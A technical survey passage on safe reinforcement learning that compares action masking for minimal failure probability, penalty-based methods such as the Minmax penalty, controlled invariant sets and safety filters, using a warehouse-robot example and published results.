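First, every policy that obeys the mask attains the minimum. Let $\pi$ be such a policy. All the actions it uses in a safe state $s$ have risk $V(s)$, so

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

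and $V$ equals 1 in unsafe states. These are the equations that the unsafe probability of $\pi$ itself has to satisfy. They may have several solutions, but the true unsafe probability $\rho^\pi$ is the smallest non-negative one, so $\rho^\pi(s) \le V(s)$. No policy has a risk below $V(s)$, so the two are equal.

The converse follows from tracking $V(s_t)$, the lowest risk still available to the agent at step $t$, along a run. An action in the mask leaves the average of $V(s_t)$ unchanged from one step to the next, and any other action raises it. No later behaviour can bring the agent's overall risk below the average of $V(s_t)$ at any step. If a policy ever takes an action outside the mask with positive probability while still safe, its overall risk is therefore above $V(s_0)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it covers policies that use the whole history.

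The second level is now an MDP with fewer actions:

$$F(s) = \max_{a \in M(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, F(s') \Big\}.$$

For $\gamma < 1$, every ordinary MDP method works on the masked problem, and a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. At the warehouse junction, the mask keeps the two aisles, and maximising reward then selects the long one. When the transition probabilities are known, two runs of a standard probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, can solve such a problem. Fan and colleagues instead learn the mask from experience.

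With a fixed horizon, both $V$ and the mask depend on the time step. For example, with one step left, the mask permits an action that makes a fall two steps later certain, because the fall comes after the horizon and the action's risk is therefore 0. If the agent can leave unsafe states, the designer has to add the flag $b_t$ and apply the mask only while no violation has happened.

### Planning with dead ends

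When both aisles are closed, the mask permits only waiting at the junction, so the parcel never arrives. A designer who wants deliveries might instead have the robot maximise its probability of reaching the dock. Researchers in automated planning studied this version of the two-level problem more than a decade before MaxSafe.

In the stochastic shortest path problem, an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. This assumption fails if every policy may lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can't reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give the example of an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. They distinguish problems in which the agent can avoid dead ends from those in which it can't, and divide the second group by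 whether a dead end carries a finite or an infinite penalty. With an infinite penalty, every policy in this group has an infinite expected cost, so a planner has to compare policies by their probability of success first and their cost second.

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, worked out the same order of priorities. Among the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, his criterion selects the one with the lowest average cost, where the average covers only the runs that succeed. In his example, an agent has three ways to leave its first state:

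| Action | Probability of reaching the goal | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| $a_2$ | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| $a_3$ | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |

(The paper gives 1.85 instead of 2.05, an arithmetic error.) An agent that minimises the average cost over all runs picks $a_3$, which earns a small reward and nearly always leads to the dead end. The two-level criterion first excludes $a_3$ and then ranks $a_1$ above $a_2$.

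The action mask does not carry over to this problem. Teichteil-Königsbuch's example has a fourth action, which leaves the agent where it is. After taking it, the agent can still take $a_1$, so its best achievable probability of success remains 0.95. The mask allows this action because no other does better, but an agent that takes it at every step never reaches the goal.

The difference comes from the first half of the proof. The highest achievable success probability solves the looping policy's equation, which at the first state is just $x = x$, but the policy's true success probability is the smallest non-negative solution, 0. Any non-negative solution is therefore only an upper bound on the true probability. An upper bound is useful for the probability of a disaster, but for the probability of success it only limits how well the policy can do.

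Teichteil-Königsbuch's remedy requires every move outside the goal to have a positive cost. Let $P^*(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of success from $s$. Wherever $P^*(s) > 0$, his algorithm repeatedly computes

$$C_n(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\, P^*(s')}{P^*(s)} \big[ c(s,a,s') + C_{n-1}(s') \big]$$

over the actions that preserve $P^*(s)$. The fractions are the transition probabilities for runs that go on to succeed. An agent that loops forever would pay without end, so the minimisation over costs rejects looping, and the limit gives an optimal policy. With free moves, or with rewards for waiting, this reasoning no longer applies. The problem also disappears if every policy is certain to end either at the goal or in an unsafe state, since reaching the goal is then equivalent to avoiding $U$.

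The choice of whether to count failed runs at the second level can change the policy even when it doesn't affect risk. In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's grid worlds, each door the agent passes makes the goal vanish with probability 0.25. Two routes have the same number of doors, but one has a lower cost for an agent that succeeds, while the other has a lower cost for an agent that keeps moving after its goal has vanished. Methods that minimised the discounted cost over all runs achieved the highest probability of success but took the second route. In 2017 Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux proposed a criterion called "minimum cost given maximum probability", which includes the cost of failed runs. MaxSafe maximises the ordinary expected return, so its choice between equally safe policies also depends on the reward the designer assigns after a failure.

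### When one penalty gives the same policy

Many designers would rather subtract a penalty $K$ for failure and run a standard algorithm once. If there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, some finite penalty always gives the bi-level policy. Let $J^*$ be the best return among the safest policies. A riskier policy $\pi$ loses to the bi-level policy once

$$K > \frac{J(\pi) - J^*}{\rho(\pi) - \rho_{\min}}.$$

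For any fixed penalty, some deterministic policy is optimal. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the largest of these ratios is finite, and any penalty above it is large enough.

For the robot, the threshold is 240. If a railing lowers the risk of a fall on the short cut to 0.0002, the short cut's expected reward rises to 9.998, and the penalty must exceed $4.998/0.0002 = 24{,}990$. In general the threshold is $5/p - 10$, where $p$ is the probability of a fall. A designer who makes the warehouse safer must therefore raise the penalty to keep the same policy, and no single penalty is large enough for every value of $p$.

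A penalty this large is also hard to learn from. With $K = 25{,}000$ and $p = 0.0002$, the short cut is worth 4.998, just below the long aisle's 5. A robot that tries the short cut 1,000 times has an 82 per cent chance of never falling, in which case it estimates the value at 10. If it falls once, the estimate is about −15. Estimating risk and reward separately avoids mixing such different magnitudes, but the robot still needs many trips to learn how often it falls.

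When the penalty is exactly at the threshold, safe and unsafe choices have the same value, so, as *Safe Value Functions* points out, an agent may choose anything from complete caution to certain failure without changing its total score. A penalty is therefore a poor way to obtain a policy with a precise, positive amount of risk. Well above the threshold, this difficulty disappears, and optimal policies for the penalised problem are deterministic, as they are for the bi-level objective.

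With continuous actions, there may be no sufficient finite penalty. Suppose the robot chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, earns a return of $x$, and falls with probability $x^2$. Only $x = 0$ minimises the risk. An agent that maximises $x - Kx^2$ chooses $x = 1/(2K)$ whenever $K$ is at least 0.5, so it moves at every finite penalty. Its risk, $1/(4K^2)$, is tiny when $K$ is large, and most designers would accept this as an approximation of the bi-level policy, which chooses $x = 0$.

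In dead-end planning, a discount factor can unintentionally act as a penalty. If every dead end costs $\alpha$ per step forever, its discounted cost is $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, which grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In two benchmark problems with this structure, Teichteil-Königsbuch found that ordinary discounted planning gave the two-level policy once $\gamma$ was above 0.95 in one problem and above 0.3 in the other. Nobody could have known these thresholds in advance. In a grid world where the cost after failure depended on the route, discounted planning did not reach the highest probability of success even with $\gamma$ above 0.99.

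### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues designed the Minmax penalty for unsafe states to produce the safest policies for any reward function with values between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. Its size is normally $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D/C$, where the "diameter" $D$ is the longest expected run and the controllability $C$ is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. Each pair of policies is compared in the state where their safety differs most. They consider only deterministic policies that are certain to reach an absorbing state eventually, which rules out endless waiting.

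A penalty $K$ above the Minmax penalty is enough to ensure that the best policy is one of the safest. Suppose the best policy is not one of the safest. Then in some state, switching to a safest policy lowers the probability of failure by at least $C$, which reduces the expected penalty by at least $CK$. A run lasts at most $D$ steps on average, so the switch reduces expected ordinary reward by at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$. (This bound requires zero to lie between the lowest and highest rewards, as it does in the paper's algorithm.) If $K$ is above the Minmax penalty, the switch is an improvement, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy was best.

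The second half of their theorem, that any smaller penalty gives an unsafe policy, is wrong, as their own example shows. In the "chain-walk", the agent receives a reward of $-1$ per move and starts next to an unsafe state. Action $a_1$ leads to a middle state with probability $1-p$ and to the unsafe state with probability $p$, and $a_2$ has these probabilities reversed. From the middle state, every action reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves the agent in place.

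An agent that gets to the middle state loses an average of $1 + 1/(1-p)$ in reward before it reaches the goal. If the penalty for a fall is larger than that, the agent prefers whichever action is more likely to lead to the middle state, which is also the safer action. The necessary penalty is therefore $1 + 1/(1-p)$ for every $p$ except 0.5, where the two actions are identical, and 1, where the agent can't get from the middle state to the goal.

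| $p$ | Safer action | Penalty needed | Minmax penalty, $D/C$ | $D$ alone | $1/C$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | $a_1$ | 2.33 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.49 | $a_1$ | 2.96 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.9 | $a_2$ | 11 | 12.5 | 10 | 1.25 |

The Minmax penalty is large enough in every row, but neither of its two components is. At $p = 0.49$, however, it is more than thirty times what the agent needs. Some of the excess is there because the penalty has to work for all reward functions. If the reward per move were $-1$ for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, the agent would need a penalty above 25.5 at $p = 0.49$, because the more dangerous action, $a_2$, would then give the higher reward per move.

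A more serious gap is that equally safe policies, such as those taking the robot's two aisles, make $C = 0$, while Nangue Tasse and colleagues restrict their theorem to problems with $C > 0$, which they call controllable. They interpret $C = 0$ as a sign that the agent's actions no longer affect what happens, and say that $C = 1$ in deterministic problems. Two safe routes are a counterexample to both statements. Most interesting problems have at least two safe routes, and the second level of the bi-level objective exists to choose between them.

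The definition is easy to fix. The proof only compares an optimal policy with a strictly safer one, so $C$ can be the smallest nonzero difference in safety between two policies. For the robot, that difference is 0.02, and the penalty is 500 with or without the side aisle.

By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues no longer claimed an exact threshold. On a poster for that year's version, they define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that gives safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, and use $D$ and $C$ only to bound it from below and above. They also report that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. A designer who knows the model can solve both levels of the problem in polynomial time, so the smallest universal penalty is harder to find than the policy it is meant to produce. In practice any sufficient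 penalty will do, and an upper bound on the smallest one is easier to find.

For agents without a model, Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid estimating $C$. Their algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, which amounts to setting $C = 1$. They expect the penalty to grow in random environments, because each accident lowers the estimated values, which widens the difference.

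In a grid world with lava, this learned penalty did grow as the agent's moves became more random, and gave a good balance between failure rate and training time. Fixed penalties that were too small left the agent unsafe, and large ones slowed training. In a harder test in Safety Gym, a simulated robot had to reach goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs, a standard algorithm (TRPO) and two constrained ones (TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO) earned high returns but kept colliding, even though the constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 0. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less. In a third task, with a single large pillar in the way, random disturbances to the robot's actions made little difference.

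The constrained algorithms in this comparison did not satisfy their limit, so the result is evidence about how easily the methods train rather than about what their objectives require. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) still uses the difference between the lowest and highest estimated values and reports safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

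The rule can fail in the warehouse example. The robot's estimated values lie between 0 and about 10, so the rule sets the penalty at about 10. Falls are so rare that they lower the short cut's average value by only 0.2 in the long run. The short cut is then worth 9.6, and the robot takes it every time. The rule works best when a bad choice is likely to end in failure. It doesn't protect against small risks that come with a good reward, which are the cases where the bi-level objective and an ordinary penalty differ most.

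### The objection to strict priority

So far the safest routes have had no risk, which makes the reward given up for safety look small. Suppose instead that the long aisle has a risk of 0.0010 and the side aisle 0.0009, and that the rewards for a safe arrival are still 5 and 4. The bi-level policy takes the side aisle, giving up about 1 unit of return, a fifth of the total, to reduce the risk by 0.0001. Over a million trips, the robot would fall about 100 fewer times and earn about a million fewer units, or roughly 10,000 units for each fall avoided.

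That may be a reasonable trade if the pit has people in it, and an absurd one if a fall only dents a parcel worth 10. But the bi-level objective would make the same choice if the risks differed by one in a billion, giving up about a billion units of reward per fall avoided. No single exchange rate between harm and reward reproduces this strict priority in every problem, because under the objective no gain in reward can justify any increase in risk.

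The choice is also unstable. If both aisles have a risk of exactly 0.0010, the robot takes the long one, but the slightest reduction in the side aisle's risk reverses the decision. In practice the risks are estimates, and the designer would need about 1.5 million trips along each aisle to tell 0.0010 from 0.0009 with a conventional statistical test (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference). With fewer trips, the robot may well lose a fifth of its return because of an estimation error.

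Defenders of strict priority can answer, as Geibel and Wysotzki did about lost lives, that some harm is irreversible and can't sensibly be measured in units of reward. This argument applies only to harm that the reward function leaves out. If irreversibility only meant that the robot could make no more deliveries, the expected return would already include that loss. The argument also supports a very large penalty better than an infinite one, particularly when the return itself includes something important, such as delivering medicine on time.

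The designer can use this argument to decide what to put in $U$. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every unsafe state as maximally unsafe, although "breaking a vase" is less serious than "hitting a baby". If both are in $U$, the agent can make bad decisions even before it considers reward. To minimise the unsafe probability, it will accept a 0.0009 chance of hitting the baby to avoid a 0.0010 chance of breaking the vase. A designer could put only hitting the baby in $U$, and either penalise breaking the vase in the reward or give it its own priority level, below hitting the baby and above reward.

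Another reply is to relax the first level by a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi) \le \rho_{\min} + \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, the robot may use the long aisle again. This is a joint chance constraint whose bound rises and falls with the lowest achievable risk, so some policy always satisfies it, even if the designer doesn't know beforehand how safe the task can be made. However, the designer has to choose $\varepsilon$, which isn't needed under strict priority.

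The tolerance also makes the optimal policy random again. The long aisle uses only half of the permitted 0.0002, so the policy uses the other half by taking the short cut at random on about one trip in 190, which raises the average return by 0.025. A designer who added the tolerance to choose between two nearly equally safe aisles probably did not want this.

To rule out such gambles, the designer can apply the tolerance to single actions and widen the mask to

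$$M_\varepsilon(s) = \{a : q(s,a) \le V(s) + \varepsilon\}.$$

At the junction this permits both aisles but not the short cut, and the second level remains an ordinary MDP. The allowances add up over longer runs, however. Each action can raise the average of $V(s_t)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so over $H$ steps the unsafe probability is at most $\rho_{\min} + H\varepsilon$. For a total tolerance of 0.0002 over 100 steps, the designer can allow only 0.000002 per action, which may be too little to permit any useful action. Without a time limit, no positive allowance per action guarantees a limit on the total risk, because a robot that accepts a small extra risk at every step may be certain to fall eventually.

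## When a policy with zero unsafe probability exists

Strict priority for safety is hardest to defend when every policy carries a small risk and the designer has to distinguish a 0.0010 probability of harm from 0.0009. If some policy carries no risk, the designer only needs to know which actions could ever lead to harm. Many methods for safe control assume that such a policy exists, though the exact assumption varies.

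### The assumption

The weaker version requires only that some policy $\pi$ has $\rho^\pi(s_0) = 0$ from the start state $s_0$. The stronger version requires a policy with zero unsafe probability from every safe state. Castellano and colleagues mention a car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, so its state is safe, but it will hit the wall in about 0.02 seconds whatever the driver does. One such state makes the stronger version false. The weaker version can still hold if the car starts parked.

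The weaker version has an exact test when there are finitely many states and actions and no time limit. A set of safe states is controlled invariant if every state in it has an action whose possible successors all lie in the set. The union of two such sets is also controlled invariant, because each state can keep an action it had, so there is a largest such set, written $\Omega^*$. A policy with zero unsafe probability from $s_0$ exists if and only if $s_0$ is in $\Omega^*$.

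An agent that starts in $\Omega^*$ can always choose an action that keeps it there, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that $\pi$ has zero unsafe probability from $s_0$, and let $R$ be the set of states it visits with positive probability. $R$ contains no unsafe state. After any history of positive probability, the policy takes some action with positive probability, and every possible successor of that action is then also in $R$. So $R$ is controlled invariant and must lie inside $\Omega^*$. The argument covers policies that use the whole history. (In continuous problems, "possible" and "has positive probability" can come apart. A robot that stops at a random point on a line could stop exactly on a nail, but the probability of that is zero.)

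### Finding the largest controlled invariant set

A short procedure finds $\Omega^*$:

1. Delete all unsafe states.
2. Delete every remaining state that has no action whose possible successors all remain.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.

A deleted state cannot belong to any controlled invariant set, because each of its actions might lead to a state that the procedure has already deleted. The remaining states form a controlled invariant set by construction, so this set must be the largest one.

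Take five states, of which only $u$ is unsafe:

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | $b$ |
| $a$ | 2 | $c$ or $d$ |
| $b$ | only one | $a$ |
| $c$ | only one | $u$ with probability 0.001, otherwise $a$ |
| $d$ | only one | $d$ |

Step 1 deletes $u$. State $c$ then has no action that is certain to avoid a deleted state, so step 2 deletes it too. State $a$ remains because action 1 leads to $b$, which leads back to $a$, and $d$ remains because the system never leaves it. The result is $\Omega^* = \{a, b, d\}$. The action mask removes action 2 at $a$, since it could lead to $c$. The weaker version of the assumption holds from $a$, but the stronger version fails because $c$ is a safe state with unavoidable risk.

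The result would be the same if $c$ led to $u$ with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001, because the procedure uses only the list of possible transitions. The designer therefore does not have to estimate their probabilities. But even a one-in-a-billion probability would rule out action 2, and with it the agent's only way of reaching $d$, however much reward it could collect there.

With a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, zero risk is easier to achieve. If the designer checks all states in each round of step 2 against the set left by the previous round, the states that remain after $k$ rounds are those from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ steps with certainty. The designer can therefore stop after $H$ rounds.

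Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use this idea to test learned policies. They look for "faults", actions that might take the agent from a state in $\Omega^*$ to one outside it. Scanning every state in every round is wasteful, so their algorithm Prop-U works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks each action that could lead to a deleted state, and deletes a state once all its actions are marked. The running time is at most proportional to the number of possible transitions. They adapted the method from two-player games, in which an opponent tries to force a failure by picking any possible outcome of each action, so the probabilities again make no difference.

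Prop-U is nevertheless slow in practice, because it may process a huge number of doomed states when the designer only wants to know about one. An earlier depth-first search, TarjanSafe, often needs to look at only a small part of the problem, but Schmalz and Jain constructed cases where its running time grows exponentially. Their alternative starts with a candidate policy and changes it as little as possible whenever it discovers a doomed state. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the existing benchmarks and exponentially faster on a planning version of Flappy Bird.

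### What a zero-risk policy makes easier

Inside $\Omega^*$ the lowest achievable risk is zero everywhere, so the first level of the bi-level objective reduces to a fixed action mask:

$$M(s) = \{a : \text{every possible successor of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

The second level works as before, and the best policy again does not need to randomise.

The different kinds of safety constraint also coincide when their limits are zero. The number of unsafe steps $N$ is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the unsafe probability is zero. The same is true of a stagewise constraint that allows no risk at any step, since the stagewise probabilities add up to that average. A designer who sets any of these limits to zero therefore permits exactly the policies that minimise the unsafe probability. The shield designed by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also becomes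 simpler. If its risk allowance is zero, every possible next state must also have an allowance of zero, which is possible only for states whose lowest risk is zero. The shield then permits the same actions as the mask. They point out that in this case their shield is almost the same as the one that introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018.

Discounting is also harmless if the critic is exact, because the discounted score is still zero only where the true risk is zero. A learned critic is never exact, so designers usually permit actions that score below a small threshold, and this can trap the agent. Suppose a corridor ends in certain failure after 100 steps, and the agent cannot turn round. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a threshold of 0.01 permits the agent to enter. Eleven steps later, every action scores more than 0.01, so the mask blocks them all, but the agent can no longer get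 out. Castellano and colleagues object to discounted critics because an agent may not be able to stay safe from every state in an approximately safe set.

### Policies that give every action some probability

Many learning algorithms use policies that never rule out an action completely. A softmax policy, for example, chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\eta}},$$

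where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the action and $\eta > 0$ is a "temperature" that controls how random the policy is. However bad an action looks, its probability stays above zero.

Such a policy cannot have zero risk if an unsafe action is available in a state it visits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policies that depend only on the current state. An action outside the mask leads out of $\Omega^*$ with positive probability, and every policy has positive risk from any state outside $\Omega^*$.

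Lowering the temperature may not help at all. In the five-state example, suppose that action 2 leads to $c$ or $d$ with equal probability, and that the policy chooses it with probability $\varepsilon$ each time the agent is in $a$. Let $p$ be the probability of moving from $c$ to $u$, and let $x$ be the unsafe probability from $a$. Then

$$x = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p + (1-p)\,x\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

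The probability $\varepsilon$ has dropped out. An agent that keeps returning to $a$ is certain to try action 2 eventually, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ only delays it. The unsafe probability is about 0.001 when $p = 0.001$ and one third when $p = 0.5$, for every positive $\varepsilon$. Only $\varepsilon = 0$ brings it down to zero. (Over a fixed number of steps, a smaller $\varepsilon$ does reduce the risk, but never to zero.)

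The designer can fix this by applying the mask before the agent draws its action, setting the probability of every masked action to zero and scaling up the rest to sum to one. The agent can still explore freely among the remaining actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* avoids the conflict differently. Its algorithm rewards randomness, but its bound on the unsafe probability is above zero, so the policy can put a little probability on risky actions.

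### Does a safety filter reduce performance?

Oh and colleagues' main theorem addresses what engineers often worry about, that an agent learns less well when a safety filter keeps overriding it. A safety filter is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. They call a filter perfect if it replaces every action the mask forbids with a permitted one and leaves permitted actions unchanged. The agent learns as if the filter were part of its environment. If the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$ and the filter outputs $\phi(s,a)$, the agent gets the reward and next state for $\phi(s,a)$.

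The guarantees require a non-empty $\Omega^*$ (also closed if states are continuous), training runs that all start inside it, a perfect filter, bounded rewards and an environment that does not change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, even if it starts with a completely random policy. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one, as long as it still explores enough. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment also has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best zero-risk policy's when it runs through the same filter.

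The last part holds because, as the agent's proposals range over all actions, the filter's outputs range over exactly the permitted ones. Maximising over proposals in the filtered environment is therefore the same as maximising over permitted actions in the original one, so both problems have the same optimal values.

Oh and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety does not reduce long-run performance, but they compare only with other zero-risk policies. The warehouse robot still earns 5 from the long aisle instead of 9.8 from the short cut. The filter must also be permissive enough. If it classified only the side aisle as safe, the robot would earn 4 however long it trained.

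The agent also has to keep the filter after training. If the filter replaces the short cut with the long aisle, both proposals earn 5, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing the short cut. Without the filter, it might take the short cut on its first trip.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside the wall. Computing $\Omega^*$ exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions in the goal task and 40 in the circle task. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate safety, along with a fallback policy meant to keep the car safe, and built two approximate filters from them.

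The value-based filter permits an action if the network's estimate is good enough. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permits the action if the car nearly stops without a violation. Since the obstacles do not move, a stationary car is safe forever.

Over five training runs on each task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter allowed some because of network errors, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered comparison methods, CPO and a version of the standard algorithm SAC that ended each episode at the first violation. Both filtered agents matched the return of unfiltered SAC on the goal task. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and reached a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because it spent no time on attempts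 that ended at the wall.

These results support the theorem's safety claim better than its performance claim. The rollout-based filter is not perfect, since it rejects any action from which its own fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, even if a better policy could. The filter lost no return, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The fallback policy took two million steps to train, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks, and the violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training. The filter also needs a simulator that predicts what will happen next, which is much easier to build for a car among fixed pillars than for one in traffic.

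### How other methods use the assumption

Some designers make the assumption true by giving the agent a special action, such as the emergency stop assumed in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If the stop always works and a stopped agent is always safe, every state in which the agent can use the stop in time belongs to $\Omega^*$.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach et al., 2020) trains a safety critic on an easy task, where failures do little damage, and then uses it to mask actions on a harder one. The proof assumes that every safe state has a "safe" action that leads to another safe state, but the formula for this assumption only requires some action to have a positive chance of reaching one. State $c$ meets this condition even if it leads to $u$ half the time, so the formula does not guarantee that any state belongs to $\Omega^*$. The proof also assumes that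 every possible transition into an unsafe state has a probability above the critic's threshold, which excludes rare accidents.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not rely on these assumptions in their experiments. When the critic approved none of the actions it considered, the agent took the one with the lowest estimated risk. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1 per cent of the time while it learned. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as it did without the critic.

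More recent methods often don't require certain safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (2026) requires only that, wherever the agent might be one step from danger, some action has a small enough chance of entering an unsafe state. An earlier method by the same team required an action that was safe with probability one. *RECREG* assumes that a backup policy starts with a risk below the designer's bound. According to its literature review, designers of classical shields usually work from a pessimistic model, so these shields suit only known environments or simple safety rules. Fan and colleagues' MaxSafe objective makes sense whether or not a zero-risk policy exists, because there is a lowest unsafe probability in either case.

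### Is the assumption realistic?

Whether a zero-risk policy exists depends on which disturbances the designer's model includes. Engineers often model random disturbances with a normal distribution, under which arbitrarily large pushes have nonzero probability. If a large enough push can always knock the agent into an unsafe state, $\Omega^*$ is empty and the assumption fails everywhere. Oh and colleagues have in mind unknown but bounded disturbances, and systems that must never fail under stated operating conditions. "Zero risk" then means no risk as long as the disturbances stay within the bounds and the conditions hold.

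A policy with zero unsafe probability quite plausibly exists for a slow wheeled robot among fixed obstacles. The robot can stop, and if the designer knows its braking distance, the set of states from which it can stop in time is a good approximation of $\Omega^*$. Legged robots and drones have no equally simple way to stay safe, since a legged robot that switches off its motors in mid-stride falls over. They need a fallback policy that has been shown to keep them balanced against every push within the bounds.

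Driving is harder because other people also affect what happens. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) try to repair an existing driving policy without changing what it already does well. They distinguish three groups of states: those from which the policy will stay safe forever, those from which a different policy could bring the car safely back to the first group, and those from which no policy can. For instance, the car may leave the first group when another driver runs a red light. Their method changes the policy only in states where recovery is possible.

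To find those states, Guan and Li train a second network on a recovery score. The score is $\beta^\tau$ if the car recovers in $\tau$ steps, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and zero if it never recovers. In theory the discount is harmless, because any positive score means that recovery is possible. The discount also favours the fastest recovery. But the networks are approximate, so the method again needs thresholds in practice.

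In 1,708 simulated urban scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, the repaired policy had 48 per cent fewer safety incidents than the original. The remaining incidents may include both collisions that no policy could have avoided and mistakes by the networks. Guan and Li's guarantee covers neither, since it assumes deterministic dynamics, exact sets and disturbances from which the car can recover.

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another driving system that masks dangerous lane changes and switches to adaptive cruise control if no safe action remains. This is a sensible precaution, but the car may still crash under cruise control.

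On public roads, the assumption is probably false if $U$ includes every collision, since another driver can hit a car waiting at a traffic light. A designer could include only collisions that the car causes, but would then have to define "cause". Deciding what counts as possible is just as difficult. If the model allows for a driver who runs the red light at any junction, the mask may forbid every junction where the car could not stop in time, and perhaps leave it parked. If the model rules out such drivers, the mask won't make the car slow down for them, although slowing down a little might prevent most of the crashes.

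## When every policy carries some risk

The car speeding towards a wall has no zero-risk policy because its starting state lies outside the largest controlled invariant set $\Omega^*$. A drone that has to stay in the air may have none because a strong enough gust can bring it down wherever it is, in which case $\Omega^*$ is empty. The bi-level objective works well when the only problem is a bad starting state, but it fails under persistent noise unless the designer reformulates the problem.

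### Starting outside the safe region

The robot on the icy ramp started in a bad state, with an unsafe probability of 0.2. Suppose it can also creep, which lowers its chance of reaching the dock at each step from 0.08 to 0.04 and its chance of sliding into the pit from 0.02 to 0.005. Creeping takes longer, but its unsafe probability is $0.005/0.045$, or about 0.11, so it is the better choice under the first level of the bi-level objective.

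This works because the agent cannot stay safe outside $\Omega^*$ forever. Let $n$ be the number of safe states outside $\Omega^*$, and let $p$ be the smallest nonzero transition probability. Every action outside $\Omega^*$ might lead to a state that the deletion procedure removed in an earlier round. Whatever the agent does, a chain of at most $n$ such transitions can take it into $U$, with probability at least $p^n$. The probability that it has reached neither $U$ nor $\Omega^*$ after $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p^n)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. So with probability 1 the agent eventually enters $U$ or reaches $\Omega^*$, where it can stay safe forever. The lowest unsafe probability is thus the lowest probability of entering $U$ before reaching $\Omega^*$, and it can take any value from 0 to 1.

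### Why an infinite horizon ranks all policies equally

If $\Omega^*$ is empty, the same argument applies to every safe state, so every policy has an unsafe probability of exactly 1. A robot on a floor that gives way with probability 0.001 at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. It would last 1,000 steps on average on this floor and ten on a floor that gives way with probability 0.1, but with no time limit the unsafe probability is 1 on both.

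Because every action has a risk of 1, the action mask in the first level of the bi-level objective permits them all, and the second level maximises reward without regard to safety. A joint chance constraint with any bound below 1 instead excludes every policy.

Continuous problems behave similarly. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state of a compact (closed and bounded) safe set if and only if the set contains no absorbing set, which is a set the system never leaves once inside. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) describes such an absorbing set as an "attractor" inside the safe set.

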